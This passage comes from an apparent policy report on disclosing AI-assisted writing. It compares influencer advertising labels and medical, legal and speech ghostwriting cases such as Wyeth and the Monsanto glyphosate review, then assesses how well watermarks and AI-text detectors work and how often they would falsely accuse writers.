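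German law also makes both the influencer and the advertiser financially liable. That gives the advertiser, which usually has more money and better lawyers, a reason to insist on a label.

The 22% is probably too low for German influencers in general. It comes from 100 accounts, 17 of which made 80% of the disclosures, so a few conscientious people account for much of the good record. Ershov and colleagues report that other work on German influencers found 40% to 60%. Some German posts may also have carried a label they didn't need. For a time, some lower courts held that an influencer who advertised at all should label nearly everything she posted, and lawyers advised clients to label posts if in doubt. Labels on unpaid posts make the compliance figures look better but make it harder for readers to tell which posts are advertisements.

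On Twitter, older and more traditional brands disclosed most, while brands founded after 2000 and those with the most followers disclosed less. The average brand's non-disclosure rate fell only from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021, but department stores did clearly better than most other kinds of business. The nine brands that moved their disclosures to the start of posts after the FTC's 2019 guidance, including Best Buy, Foot Locker and Disney, also reduced their non-disclosure rate by about 39 percentage points more than other brands did. Companies like these have legal departments and long-established reputations, and regulators can find them easily.

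Bertaglia and colleagues found that in Germany, influencers with more than 500,000 followers disclosed 15% of their posts as advertising, while smaller influencers disclosed 18%. They had expected the larger influencers to disclose more because regulators pay more attention to them. The percentages are shares of all posts, not of advertisements, so the larger influencers may have advertised less.

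Mitchell proposes a voluntary disclosure scheme that uses the difference between established and newer brands. Firms that joined would accept penalties for hiding advertisements, so readers could trust their unlabelled posts, while firms that stayed out would say so publicly and face no fines. Large, traditional companies would have a reason to join, and regulators would no longer have to search the whole internet. For AI writing, the obvious members would be newspapers and public agencies, which publish under their own names and want readers to keep believing them. Mitchell says nobody has yet studied such a scheme in practice, and it would work only if somebody checked the members' unlabelled posts.

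## The record of ghostwriting disclosure rules

Ghostwriting is closer to AI-assisted writing than hidden influencer sponsorship is, because readers see one person's name on words that came largely from somewhere else. Many influencers who hide a sponsor still write their own posts. Medical journals require authors to disclose help with writing, American courts disagree about whether it must be disclosed, and politicians are generally not expected to mention their speechwriters.

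### Ghost authors and honorary authors

A ghost author contributes substantially to an article but is not listed as an author, while an honorary author is listed without having done enough to deserve it. According to *Honorary Authorship* (Quaia and Crimi, 2021), the most common honorary author is someone senior in the department who may have helped to secure funding. An article has both kinds of author when a drug company's writer drafts it and an academic who did little of the work signs it.

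Most medical journals take their definition of an author from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). For years its three criteria required an author to contribute substantially to the research, draft the article or revise it critically, and approve the final version. In 2013 the committee added a fourth criterion, accountability for the whole work. A hired writer who only puts other people's results into words does not meet these criteria, so the committee wants the writer named in the acknowledgements instead.

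Jeffrey Lacasse, who studies ghostwriting, explains in Reuters Health's *Many Medical Journals Lack Ghostwriting Policies* that the authorship criteria have a loophole. A company can keep a ghostwriter off the list of authors by never asking for the writer's final approval. Later in 2013 the committee warned against using the criteria to exclude people who would otherwise qualify. But an editor can't tell from a manuscript whether a contributor was never asked for approval.

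### What authors and writers admit

Two surveys give the best estimates of how often ghost authorship happened. *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors* reports the results of a confidential questionnaire mailed to corresponding authors whose articles appeared in six medical journals in 1996. A team from the American Medical Association and its journal, *JAMA*, repeated the survey for articles from 2008, and the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen summarises the results.

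| | Articles from 1996 | Articles from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires sent | 1,179 | About 900 |
| Replies | 809 (69%) | 630 (70%) |
| Had an honorary author | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Had a ghost author | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Had either or both | 29% | 21% |

The fall in ghost authorship was statistically significant, but the fall in honorary authorship was not. Only three of the six journals were the same in both surveys. The other three in the first survey were smaller journals that publish supplements, which companies often sponsor, while those in the second were leading journals such as *The Lancet*. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change of journals.

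Authors were also reporting on their own misconduct, and those who would lie to a journal might lie in a survey too. *PLoS Medicine* had strict rules on ghostwriting, yet 7.6% of its responding authors admitted to a ghost author. Its chief editor, Ginny Barbour, told a meeting of editors that she felt authors had "basically" lied to the journal, according to Our Bodies Ourselves, a women's health organisation. Journals that made authors list their individual contributions did no better than journals that didn't.

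Medical writers have also been asked about ghostwriting. Members of the American and European medical writers' associations said that 42% of their contributions went unacknowledged in 2008, down from 62% in 2005. The 2008 figure is close to a non-disclosure rate, and it is far lower than the 96% that Ershov and colleagues estimated for advertisements on Twitter. The rate for all medical writers is probably higher, since those who join a professional association have more reason to follow its standards. The two sets of answers are compatible if writers worked on about 19% of articles, because 42% of 19% is about 7.9%. This assumes that every ghost author was a professional writer, though some were probably statisticians or company scientists.

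Journals had done little to enforce the rules. In 2013, Xavier Bosch and colleagues searched the websites of 399 medical journals for policies on ghostwriting. About 17% mentioned it and one in ten defined it, but only 4% explained how they detected it and 6% how they responded. Christine Laine, editor of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that the study overlooked journals that address ghostwriting without using the word, as the ICMJE does. This is a fair point about definitions, but a general definition of authorship doesn't do much to help journals detect ghostwriting. Universities had similar gaps. *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States* (Lacasse and Leo, 2010) found that only 10 of 50 centers explicitly prohibited ghostwriting.

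*And the credit goes to …*, a more recent survey of social scientists, found that about 3% of 1,878 papers had a ghost author by the ICMJE criteria, while 43% had at least one honorary author. The fields differ too much for a comparison over time, but the survey suggests that researchers take undeserved credit far more often than they hide a colleague's contribution. Someone who signs a chatbot's draft almost unread is also taking undeserved credit.

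### Wyeth's articles on hormone therapy

The drug company Wyeth sold Premarin and Prempro, hormone treatments for menopause. Between 1997 and 2003, the medical communications company DesignWrite produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications about them for Wyeth. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) reconstructs the process from the companies' internal documents.

DesignWrite wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth. It worked Wyeth's comments into a second draft, and only then sent the article to the academic whose name would appear on it. The academic's comments, if there were any, went into a third draft. DesignWrite then helped submit the article and sometimes answered the journal's reviewers. It charged $25,000 for each of four clinical trial reports and at first $20,000 for a review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics received money for signing.

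The message of a ghostwritten paper was sometimes chosen before its author. At a planning meeting in 2000, someone suggested John Eden as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins, one of the two kinds of hormone in Prempro, cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter's instructions listed reasons why they might not cause it. The paper appeared in 2003 and described the evidence against progestins as inconsistent. By then the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, had found that the combined treatment increased the risk of breast cancer.

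Some of the academics did real work. Sandra Leiblum asked whether she would be "more of an 'editor'" than the main writer, found many factual errors in the material DesignWrite sent her, and refused to be an author until the company made the many changes she asked for. Another tried to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author and failed. Fugh-Berman concludes that authors could generally make revisions as long as they kept the marketing message.

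Wyeth's ghostwriting became public through lawsuits. More than 14,000 people sued the company over breast cancers that developed while they were taking Prempro, and the litigation produced about 1,500 documents on Wyeth's publishing. The public could read them only after *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal them. DesignWrite's staff had also given sworn testimony.

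In 2001 Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for a meeting and a journal supplement that played down the risk of breast cancer, and copies of the supplement went to 128,000 physicians. The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite, which had prepared the drafts. Readers could see who had paid, but the word "unrestricted" suggested that Wyeth had not influenced the content.

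Fugh-Berman believes that such articles "almost certainly" contributed to the use of hormones by millions of women who had no medical need for them. This is plausible because so many doctors received the articles. But the documents can't show how many prescriptions the articles caused, because hormone therapy was already popular and doctors heard about it from many other sources. Fugh-Berman had also been a paid expert witness in the litigation, although nobody paid her for her article.

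A campaign for the drug Neurontin had a similar record. According to Inside Higher Ed, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, traced 24 articles that a communications company proposed in the late 1990s with a $160,000 grant from the manufacturer, Parke-Davis. Journals published 13 of them. One author disclosed a fee and another a grant, but none disclosed the companies' part in the writing. Fewer than half of the journals had defined authorship at the time, and none explicitly prohibited payment for ghostwriting. Lisa Bero, one of the researchers, urged journals to ask authors directly whether anyone had ghostwritten the paper and to check the answers. Editors objected that checking would take too much time and money.

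### The glyphosate review of 2000

In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* of research on Roundup, a weedkiller made by Monsanto, and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The three scientists, all from outside the company, concluded that under the expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

Emails that emerged in 2017, during a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their cancer, suggested that Monsanto had ghostwritten the 2000 review. A Monsanto employee planning a later paper proposed that the company do the writing while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and added that Monsanto had handled that review the same way. Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), by the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes,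 also describes messages in which employees praised one another for "writing" the manuscript. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that Monsanto's staff did enough to count as authors.

Unlike the Wyeth supplement, the glyphosate review did acknowledge the company's scientists. It thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and "through many other discussions", and named several who had given "scientific support". Few readers would infer from this that the company may have drafted much of the article. Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist who has worked for Monsanto and Bayer, disagrees. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), he says he would expect company scientists to have supplied written summaries of the studies. As with an influencer's thanks to a brand, only people who already know how the business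 works can tell what the acknowledgement means.

Kaurov and Oreskes found that the review was in the top 0.1% of papers on glyphosate by citations, and that the vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its doubtful origins. Public agencies, including the CDC and New Zealand's health service, cited it without a caveat even after 2017. Some Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors kept it out, defending the citation because the review was peer-reviewed and no journal had retracted it.

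The journal did nothing until July 2025, when Kaurov and Oreskes asked for a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes the co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, as saying that this was the first complaint he had received. The investigation took a month, and the retraction notice appeared in November 2025, by which time other papers had cited the review 614 times. Van den Berg objected mainly to the apparent role of Monsanto employees as unnamed co-writers. He also criticised the review for relying on unpublished Monsanto studies about cancer when other studies existed. Nestle (2026) lists further points from the notice, including possible undisclosed payments from Monsanto to the authors.

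Many toxicologists think the journal was wrong to retract the paper. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, July 2026) argues that the notice identified no fraud or scientific error and that independent reviews with access to all the data had reached similar conclusions. Borgert adds in his interview that the European Food Safety Authority looked into the ghostwriting claim and found that its reviewers had understood Monsanto's role and that later research made the question irrelevant to its assessment.

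Several people who wrote the editorial have a stake in the dispute. One is Helmut Greim, whose 2015 review of glyphosate is under investigation for the same reason. Another edits *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, the journal that published Greim's review. But their scientific argument doesn't depend on their independence, and ghostwriting alone can't show that glyphosate is dangerous. EFSA's defence applies to specialists who read acknowledgements closely and have the original studies, but not to a doctor or a Wikipedia editor who took the review as the judgement of three outside experts.

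The dispute has reached other papers. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is examining Greim's review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 paper, citing its statement that he and Kier had "sole responsibility" for the writing. According to a *Mother Jones* investigation, the US Environmental Protection Agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the paper. The Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026), says that the agency never told the public and kept relying on the paper.

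In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell most when someone else exposed a sender's use of AI, but all the participants heard about the exposure. The evidence of ghostwriting in the glyphosate review was public for eight years, and most people who cited the paper either missed it or ignored it. A disclosure on the article would at least have reached the readers who opened it.

### Professional writers who are named

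Companies can use writers without hiding them. *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009) notes that many journals let professional writers contribute without being authors, provided that the paper acknowledges their role. *Ghostwriting*, a *PLoS Medicine* editorial prompted by the Wyeth documents, accepts that medical writers have a legitimate place in preparing manuscripts but objects to hiding any involvement beyond technical support such as copy-editing. Springer Nature and the European Commission exempt light AI editing from disclosure for much the same reason.

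The journal *Neurology* went further, requiring authors to list as a co-author, with full disclosure, any medical writer who wrote the first draft or answered the reviewers' comments. DesignWrite's staff did both for some of Wyeth's articles, so the rule would have required listing them as co-authors. It also closes Lacasse's loophole because it applies to writers who did this work, regardless of whether anyone asked for their approval. The rule still relies on authors to tell the truth, and it is unclear whether it has reduced ghostwriting at *Neurology*.

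Naming the writer would have solved only part of the problem with Wyeth's articles. A line thanking a DesignWrite employee for "editorial assistance" would not have told doctors that Wyeth's marketing department had discussed the outline. *Medical Ghost-Writing* explains the worry by comparing such articles with advertisements, which at least carry the manufacturer's name. To show doctors whose interests had shaped an article, a disclosure that named the writer also had to name whoever paid.

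### Court papers by unnamed lawyers

Some people who represent themselves in US courts pay a lawyer to draft documents that they then file under their own names. In 2007, the American Bar Association, the country's main professional body for lawyers, advised in Formal Opinion 07-446 that a lawyer may give such help without telling the court or making sure that the client does. The opinion replaced advice from 1978 that had objected to extensive undisclosed help.

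The main argument for disclosure is that judges read the filings of unrepresented people generously, so undisclosed help from a lawyer gives the litigant an unfair advantage. The ABA replied that a judge will notice effective help from a lawyer, and that ineffective help gives no advantage. It also reasoned that the lawyer deceives nobody unless the client falsely claims to have had no legal help.

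The opinion doesn't bind judges, and several federal courts had already taken the opposite view. In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called a ghostwritten appeal brief a misrepresentation to the court and held that a lawyer who writes such a brief must sign it. Under federal rules, anyone who signs a filing vouches for it and can face sanctions if it has no proper basis. A lawyer who doesn't sign avoids this risk and leaves it with a client who may not be able to judge the legal argument.

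Other courts have sided with the ABA. In 2011 the appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York, declined to discipline a lawyer for ghostwriting in *In re Liu*. It cited the ABA's opinion and found no sign that she had sought an unfair advantage. State rules also differ. Florida requires the document to state that the litigant prepared it with the assistance of counsel, while California lets the lawyer remain unmentioned. Much like an AI label, Florida's notice discloses that the litigant had help, but not who gave it or how much.

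The ABA's argument is weak for AI-assisted text. Judges may well recognise a lawyer's drafting, but readers are bad at recognising a chatbot's. The other half of the argument fails too, because a chatbot can write a fluent brief that contains bad law. The judge might be less lenient with the litigant because the brief reads well, and the litigant might still lose because the law is wrong.

### Speeches and opinion pieces

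Politicians and executives use speechwriters without naming them, and hardly anyone calls this deceptive. *Medical Ghost-Writing* distinguishes medical ghostwriting from the ghostwriting of speeches, autobiographies and fiction. Audiences generally know that a president doesn't write every speech. Forgetting this does them little harm, because a president who promises a tax cut is bound by the promise no matter who wrote it.

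Opinion articles fall between speeches and research. *Physics Today* reports that STAT, a health news outlet, found that an article under a doctor's name did not meet its standards. The journalist Charles Seife called the affair proof that industry ghostwriting reaches beyond scientific journals. *Physics Today* also discusses a 2011 commentary in *The Guardian*, which asked why newspapers let the rich and powerful put their names to articles others wrote, when a journalism student would fail for doing the same. The usual defence is that a public figure's article is a speech in print. That defence works for a minister announcing a policy, but not for a doctor whose experience is the reason to believe the article.

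### When responsibility can replace disclosure

These cases suggest that disclosure matters most when readers treat the author's name as evidence that the text is right. Doctors who read the Wyeth reviews thought an independent expert had weighed the studies, and that was their main reason to believe the conclusions. If someone else had weighed them, the named expert could not make up for that by accepting responsibility afterwards. Disclosure matters less for a speech, which is mostly a commitment by the speaker, because listeners only need to know who will answer for it.

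AI-assisted messages can likewise commit the sender, serve as evidence about the sender, or do both. An email announcing a new work schedule commits the manager who sends it. A cover letter is evidence of the applicant's skill, and an apology is evidence of regret, so both lose value if the words came from elsewhere, as Khadpe and colleagues found for apologies. A boil-water notice commits the agency to its advice, but residents also take it as a sign that someone competent read the laboratory results.

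Holding signers responsible has a mixed record as a substitute for disclosure, because it depends on enforcement. In court, a judge can sanction the person who signed a filing within the same case. In medicine, very little happened to academics who put their names to ghostwritten articles, even though the rules made them publicly responsible for the content. Simon Stern and Trudo Lemmens argue in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* (2011) that journals, universities and professional bodies had all failed to impose effective sanctions, and propose that academics who lend their names should face liability for fraud. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, told *Science* in 2017 that it had found no evidence that he broke its policy against ghostwritten papers.

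Disclosure rules did somewhat better in medicine than on social media, if the writers' own figures are right, but they worked worst where companies had the most to hide. None of the 13 Neurontin articles disclosed the companies' part in the writing. Detection was slow and depended on luck. Krimsky (2018) lists lead, vinyl chloride, asbestos, tobacco and pharmaceuticals among the subjects of lawsuits that brought such documents to light. Without thousands of injured or angry customers, there is usually no lawsuit to reveal them. Even when there is a lawsuit, the documents can stay secret. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* names five drugs whose ghostwriting records remained under seal. An academic deciding whether to sign a ready-made article therefore had little reason to fear being caught.

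The ghostwriting record supports the EU's human-review exception only conditionally. Leiblum shows that an expert who checks a draft properly can improve it a great deal. But the exception would also excuse an expert who checked every fact in an AI draft and missed its slant, which is the kind of review Wyeth hoped for from its authors. Responsibility also deters carelessness only if the person who approved the text has something to lose.

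### How far the comparison with AI holds

DesignWrite's working method was nearly the same as AI-assisted writing. The company turned an outline into a draft and sent it to someone who could change it but often had little reason to. Röttger's participants likewise usually left the AI's paragraph unchanged. Neither doctors nor the recipients of ordinary emails suspected that anyone else had written the text.

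Ghostwriting and chatbot use leave different evidence. A ghostwriter can testify about who chose the message and what the author changed. The Wyeth files also contained invoices, meeting notes and successive drafts, because several companies and departments had to work together. Someone who writes with a chatbot may be the only person who knows. No colleague can object, ask for credit or talk to a journalist, and a monthly subscription leaves no invoice for a particular article.

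A chat history can be better evidence than testimony because it may preserve every instruction and draft word for word. But the user can often delete it, and a model running on the user's own computer leaves no copy with a provider. How long records are kept also matters. The Monsanto emails became public 17 years after the glyphosate review appeared, so a log kept only for the six months that China's rules require would have been deleted long before then.

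AI also removes most of the cost that once limited ghostwriting. When a ghostwritten review cost $20,000 or more, only a company with a product to sell had much reason to buy one. A chatbot can draft a review for almost nothing, so many more people will sign text they didn't write. Most of them will have far less at stake than Wyeth did, so each case will be less worth investigating, and lawsuits like those that exposed Wyeth and Monsanto will expose very few of them.

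The most important difference is motive. DesignWrite worked for a company that wanted doctors to prescribe its drugs, while a chatbot usually writes only for the person using it. The main risks of ordinary AI help are therefore errors and distortions that the sender didn't intend. But a drug company could use a chatbot to draft an article and then find an academic to sign it. An "AI generated" label on that article would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the company's role, so AI labels can't replace rules that make authors disclose who paid for a text and who chose its message.

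Researchers who surveyed medical ghostwriting could ask both the writers and the named authors, and compare their answers. Researchers studying undisclosed AI help can't survey a chatbot. The nearest equivalent would be to compare providers' records of how many drafts people request for a given purpose with the number of texts that declare AI help. Providers would have to share those records, and users would have to accept that their requests were being counted.

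## Technical tests of marking and detecting mixed text

A disclosure rule deters violations only if someone can detect them. Ghostwriters left invoices, drafts and witnesses, but when someone writes with a chatbot, an inspector usually has only the finished text. Software can test that text for a watermark, which EU law in effect requires AI providers to add to longer texts, or, if it is unmarked, compare it with the way language models tend to write.

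### How word choices carry a watermark

A language model writes one token at a time, and at most points several tokens would fit. A sentence that begins "Residents should" could continue with "boil" or "avoid". A provider can hide a pattern in these choices. In one simple design, a secret key marks half of the possible next tokens as favoured, choosing a new half at every step, and the model picks favoured tokens slightly more often. The text reads normally, but anyone who holds the key can count the favoured tokens.

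In text without the watermark, about 50% of tokens should be favoured, as if each were decided by a coin toss. Suppose the watermark raises this to 60%. A watermarked sentence of 25 tokens then has about 15 favoured tokens, but ordinary text of the same length has 15 or more about one time in five, so the count is weak evidence of a watermark. A watermarked letter of 400 tokens has about 240, which fewer than one in 20,000 ordinary letters of that length would reach by chance.

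The same arithmetic gives the share of watermarked texts that a test would miss. The table assumes the test is set to wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary texts.

| Length of text | Favoured tokens needed for a flag | Watermarked texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 62 | 62% |
| 200 tokens | 117 | 31% |
| 400 tokens | 224 | 5% |

A person's own words dilute the pattern. If the sender writes half of the 400-token letter herself, the expected share of favoured tokens falls to 55%, and the test misses about 64% of such letters instead of 5%. Editing and translation also weaken the pattern, because they replace tokens that the model chose. A provider could make the model choose favoured tokens more often, but the model would then have less freedom to pick the best word.

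Watermarks have a clear advantage over judgements of style. The tester can calculate the false alarm rate in advance, and that rate should be about the same for every writer because the watermark's key does not depend on how anyone writes.

### The EU code's rules for free-form text

Bontcheva and colleagues set the EU code's threshold for watermarks at 200 tokens because current techniques achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Shorter text has no mark, so it can produce no detection result, as Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) points out. This applies even to a short email written entirely by a chatbot.

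Providers may limit the watermark test to verified experts, but only until more reliable methods become standard. The limit protects writers from accusations by people who don't understand its error rates.

The code sets no maximum error rate. Providers must demonstrate low error rates and check that their marks survive paraphrase and translation as far as is technically feasible, but they may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark tests work together. Before then, an inspector may have to try one provider's test after another. Ten independent tests that each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts would together wrongly flag nearly 10% of them.

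Providers may also keep a log of what their systems write and compare suspicious texts with it. They could identify even a short email this way if nobody has changed it much. But logging is optional, and the code gives users control over what the provider stores and for how long, so inspectors can't count on finding a record.

### Software that judges style

Detection software can work on text that carries no mark. Some detectors are trained on examples of human and AI writing, while others measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since AI tends to choose likelier words than people do. A false positive is a human text that the software flags as AI, and a false negative is an AI text that it passes as human. Bontcheva and colleagues call this forensic detection, and they made it optional because they don't consider it mature enough to meet the requirements of Article 50.

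One reason to be cautious about detectors is that they can learn the peculiarities of their training examples. The detectors in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) scored nearly as well as the best on standard benchmarks but failed on unfamiliar kinds of text and on text from unfamiliar AI models.

The commercial detector Pangram has the best record of not mistaking human text for AI text. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Jabarian and Imas in which it was the only detector to keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Later independent tests found lower rates. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated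 web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. Pangram gave Visokay's team free credits but had no say in the research.

Visokay and colleagues also tested a free model from the same company. They set it to flag 1% of human text on a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of old English web pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The flags clustered on particular websites, probably because the model was reacting to page templates. A false-positive rate measured on one collection of texts may therefore be far too low for another.

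Results for text written entirely by AI are more uneven. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero caught every text by three recent models and flagged none of 200 human texts, although a sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of English AI texts in a large benchmark, mostly by models from around 2023. It missed 29% of AI texts in other languages.

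Detectors have particular trouble with new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce human-written abstracts to key points and write new abstracts from them, much as a manager might have a chatbot turn notes into an email. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. It missed about a third on average, and more in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%). At the end of September, Pangram retired the version they had tested, and its successor may do better.

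The pair trained their own detectors to find out why detection fails, setting each to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector that had seen only Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4%. Detection was worst when a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. All 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all the models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

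These differences affect whether senders have a reason to disclose. In the earlier example, with a cost of 100 and a penalty of 500, the chance of detection had to exceed 20% for disclosure to be worthwhile. Pangram caught 93.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 20.2% of the Muse-Glimmer ones, so a sender using Muse-Glimmer would have almost no reason to disclose, even if an inspector checked every message and treated every flag as proof.

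### Texts that a person and a chatbot wrote together

Most test collections contain text that AI wrote or rewrote in a single step. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded 99 people as they wrote essays and scientific texts, most of them with a chatbot that could continue or revise a passage. The recordings show who contributed each word. In the 362 texts they kept, AI contributed about half the words on average, and authorship switched between person and AI about 23 times in some 460 words, or roughly once every 20 words. That is far too often for a watermark test to pick out the AI's passages one by one.

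The team counted a text as AI if at least half of it came from the chatbot. Of the 148 texts below that threshold, Pangram wrongly flagged 23 (15.5%) and GPTZero 17 (11.5%). The best of eight open detectors flagged 60%, and the other seven flagged at least 96%. Of the 148 texts, 95 contained no AI writing. If Pangram flagged none of those 95, it flagged 23 of the 53 texts with some AI writing, or 43%.

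Whether those 23 flags were mistakes depends on the rule. Pangram was right that AI had contributed, but under a rule that allows AI to write a minority of the text, the flags would be false accusations. Rules that allow only light editing are harder still to enforce, as the next table shows. The first two rows come from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), in which AI lightly refined published abstracts. The last row comes from Dycke and colleagues, who applied a rule that lets AI polish the language but not write new content.

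| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts from 2013–15, lightly edited by AI | 64% | 38% |
| Abstracts from 2023–25, lightly edited by AI | 80% | 49% |
| Sentences that a polishing-only rule allows | 60% | 54% |

Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–15, so the light editing caused the flags in the first row. If a journal that exempts AI copy-editing, as Springer Nature's do, treated every flag as undisclosed chatbot use, it would accuse many authors who had followed its policy. The detectors analyze only the text, but such a policy depends on what the writer asked the AI to do.

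Detectors often have a separate label for mixed text, but it can be less reliable than the label for pure AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled an essay as AI, but their false-positive rates were higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, and much higher for Pangram. Visokay and colleagues also counted mixed labels but found only two false positives in 20,100 pages. The difference could be due to the version of Pangram or the kind of text.

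Good detectors can also disagree, which matters for newspaper audits that rely on them. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified 108 of 500 articles as human that Pangram had classified as AI.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations from the detector's scope. A regulator would therefore need other evidence to enforce the labelling of unreviewed machine translations.

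### Writers working in a second language

People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which a detector may mistake for a machine's predictable wording. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Liang and others found several popular detectors to be biased against non-native English speakers. The detection company Turnitin replied that it had found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum length, but a job applicant's cover letter may be shorter than that.

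Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, studied 135,389 manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service, which employs one of the three researchers. On manuscripts from before 2023, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors that rely on simple measures of predictability flagged almost everything. The detector Binoculars flagged almost nothing, but when Nakajima and Mizuno set it to flag only 1% of human abstracts, it missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites.

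Human editing also changed the detectors' false-positive rates. After a native speaker corrected the manuscripts, one detector's rate rose from 19.9% to 27.3% and another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, although no AI had written either version. A writer who pays for English editing therefore can't know whether it will make a false accusation more or less likely.

Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native speakers, so their figures show large errors but can't show whether there is bias against second-language writers. They also didn't test Pangram or GPTZero. Both did well on published abstracts, but those results may not carry over to second-language writers, because journals and co-authors have usually polished the English.

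### How many accused senders would be innocent

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many wrong accusations if few senders use AI. Suppose an inspector tests 10,000 messages with a detector that catches 80% of AI-assisted messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 10% of the messages are AI-assisted, the detector catches 800 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 that people wrote alone. If the inspector accuses the sender of every flagged message, 90 of the 890 accusations, or about 10%, are wrong.

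If half of the messages are AI-assisted, the detector correctly flags 4,000 and wrongly flags 50, so only 1.2% of the flagged messages were written without AI. The next table repeats the calculation with other false-positive rates from the tests above.

| False-positive rate | Innocent share of accused if 10% of messages are AI-assisted | Innocent share if 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Pangram, old abstracts) | 0.2% | 0.03% |
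| 1% (a common setting) | 10% | 1.2% |
| 4.5% (free Pangram model, old web pages) | 34% | 5% |
| 15.5% (Pangram, texts less than half AI) | 64% | 16% |

The last row applies only under a rule that allows a minority of AI writing. Poor detection also raises the share of accused senders who are innocent, because the detector flags fewer guilty senders but just as many innocent ones. If it caught only 20% of AI-assisted messages, about what Pangram managed with Muse-Glimmer, that share would rise from 10% to 31% at a 1% false-positive rate and 10% AI use.

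Nakajima and Mizuno report that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS screened one of its 2026 tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total. That implies about 970 submissions, so a false-positive rate of 1% would account for at most ten of the rejections. Authors who had used AI only lightly were probably at greater risk of rejection than those who hadn't used it.

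A sender who used AI can also have broken no rule, because many AI-assisted texts need no label. Suppose the 10,000 messages are articles on matters of public interest, 10% of them are AI-assisted, and editors have properly reviewed three-quarters of the AI-assisted ones. Of the 800 AI-assisted articles that the detector flags, 600 fall under the human-review exception. Adding the 90 false positives, 690 of the 890 flagged articles, or 78%, break no rule. Even with no false positives, the share would be 75%.

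Under the EU rule, a flag can justify asking a publisher to say who reviewed the article, but it can't establish a breach. The publisher may also be unable to prove that it complied, because the code requires so few records of review.

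## Audits and surveys of AI disclosure in practice

Detectors are better at estimating how many texts in a large collection involved AI than at judging any one of them. Researchers can therefore run a detector over thousands of published texts, check the flagged ones for disclosures, and estimate how often writers disclose AI help.

### American newspapers

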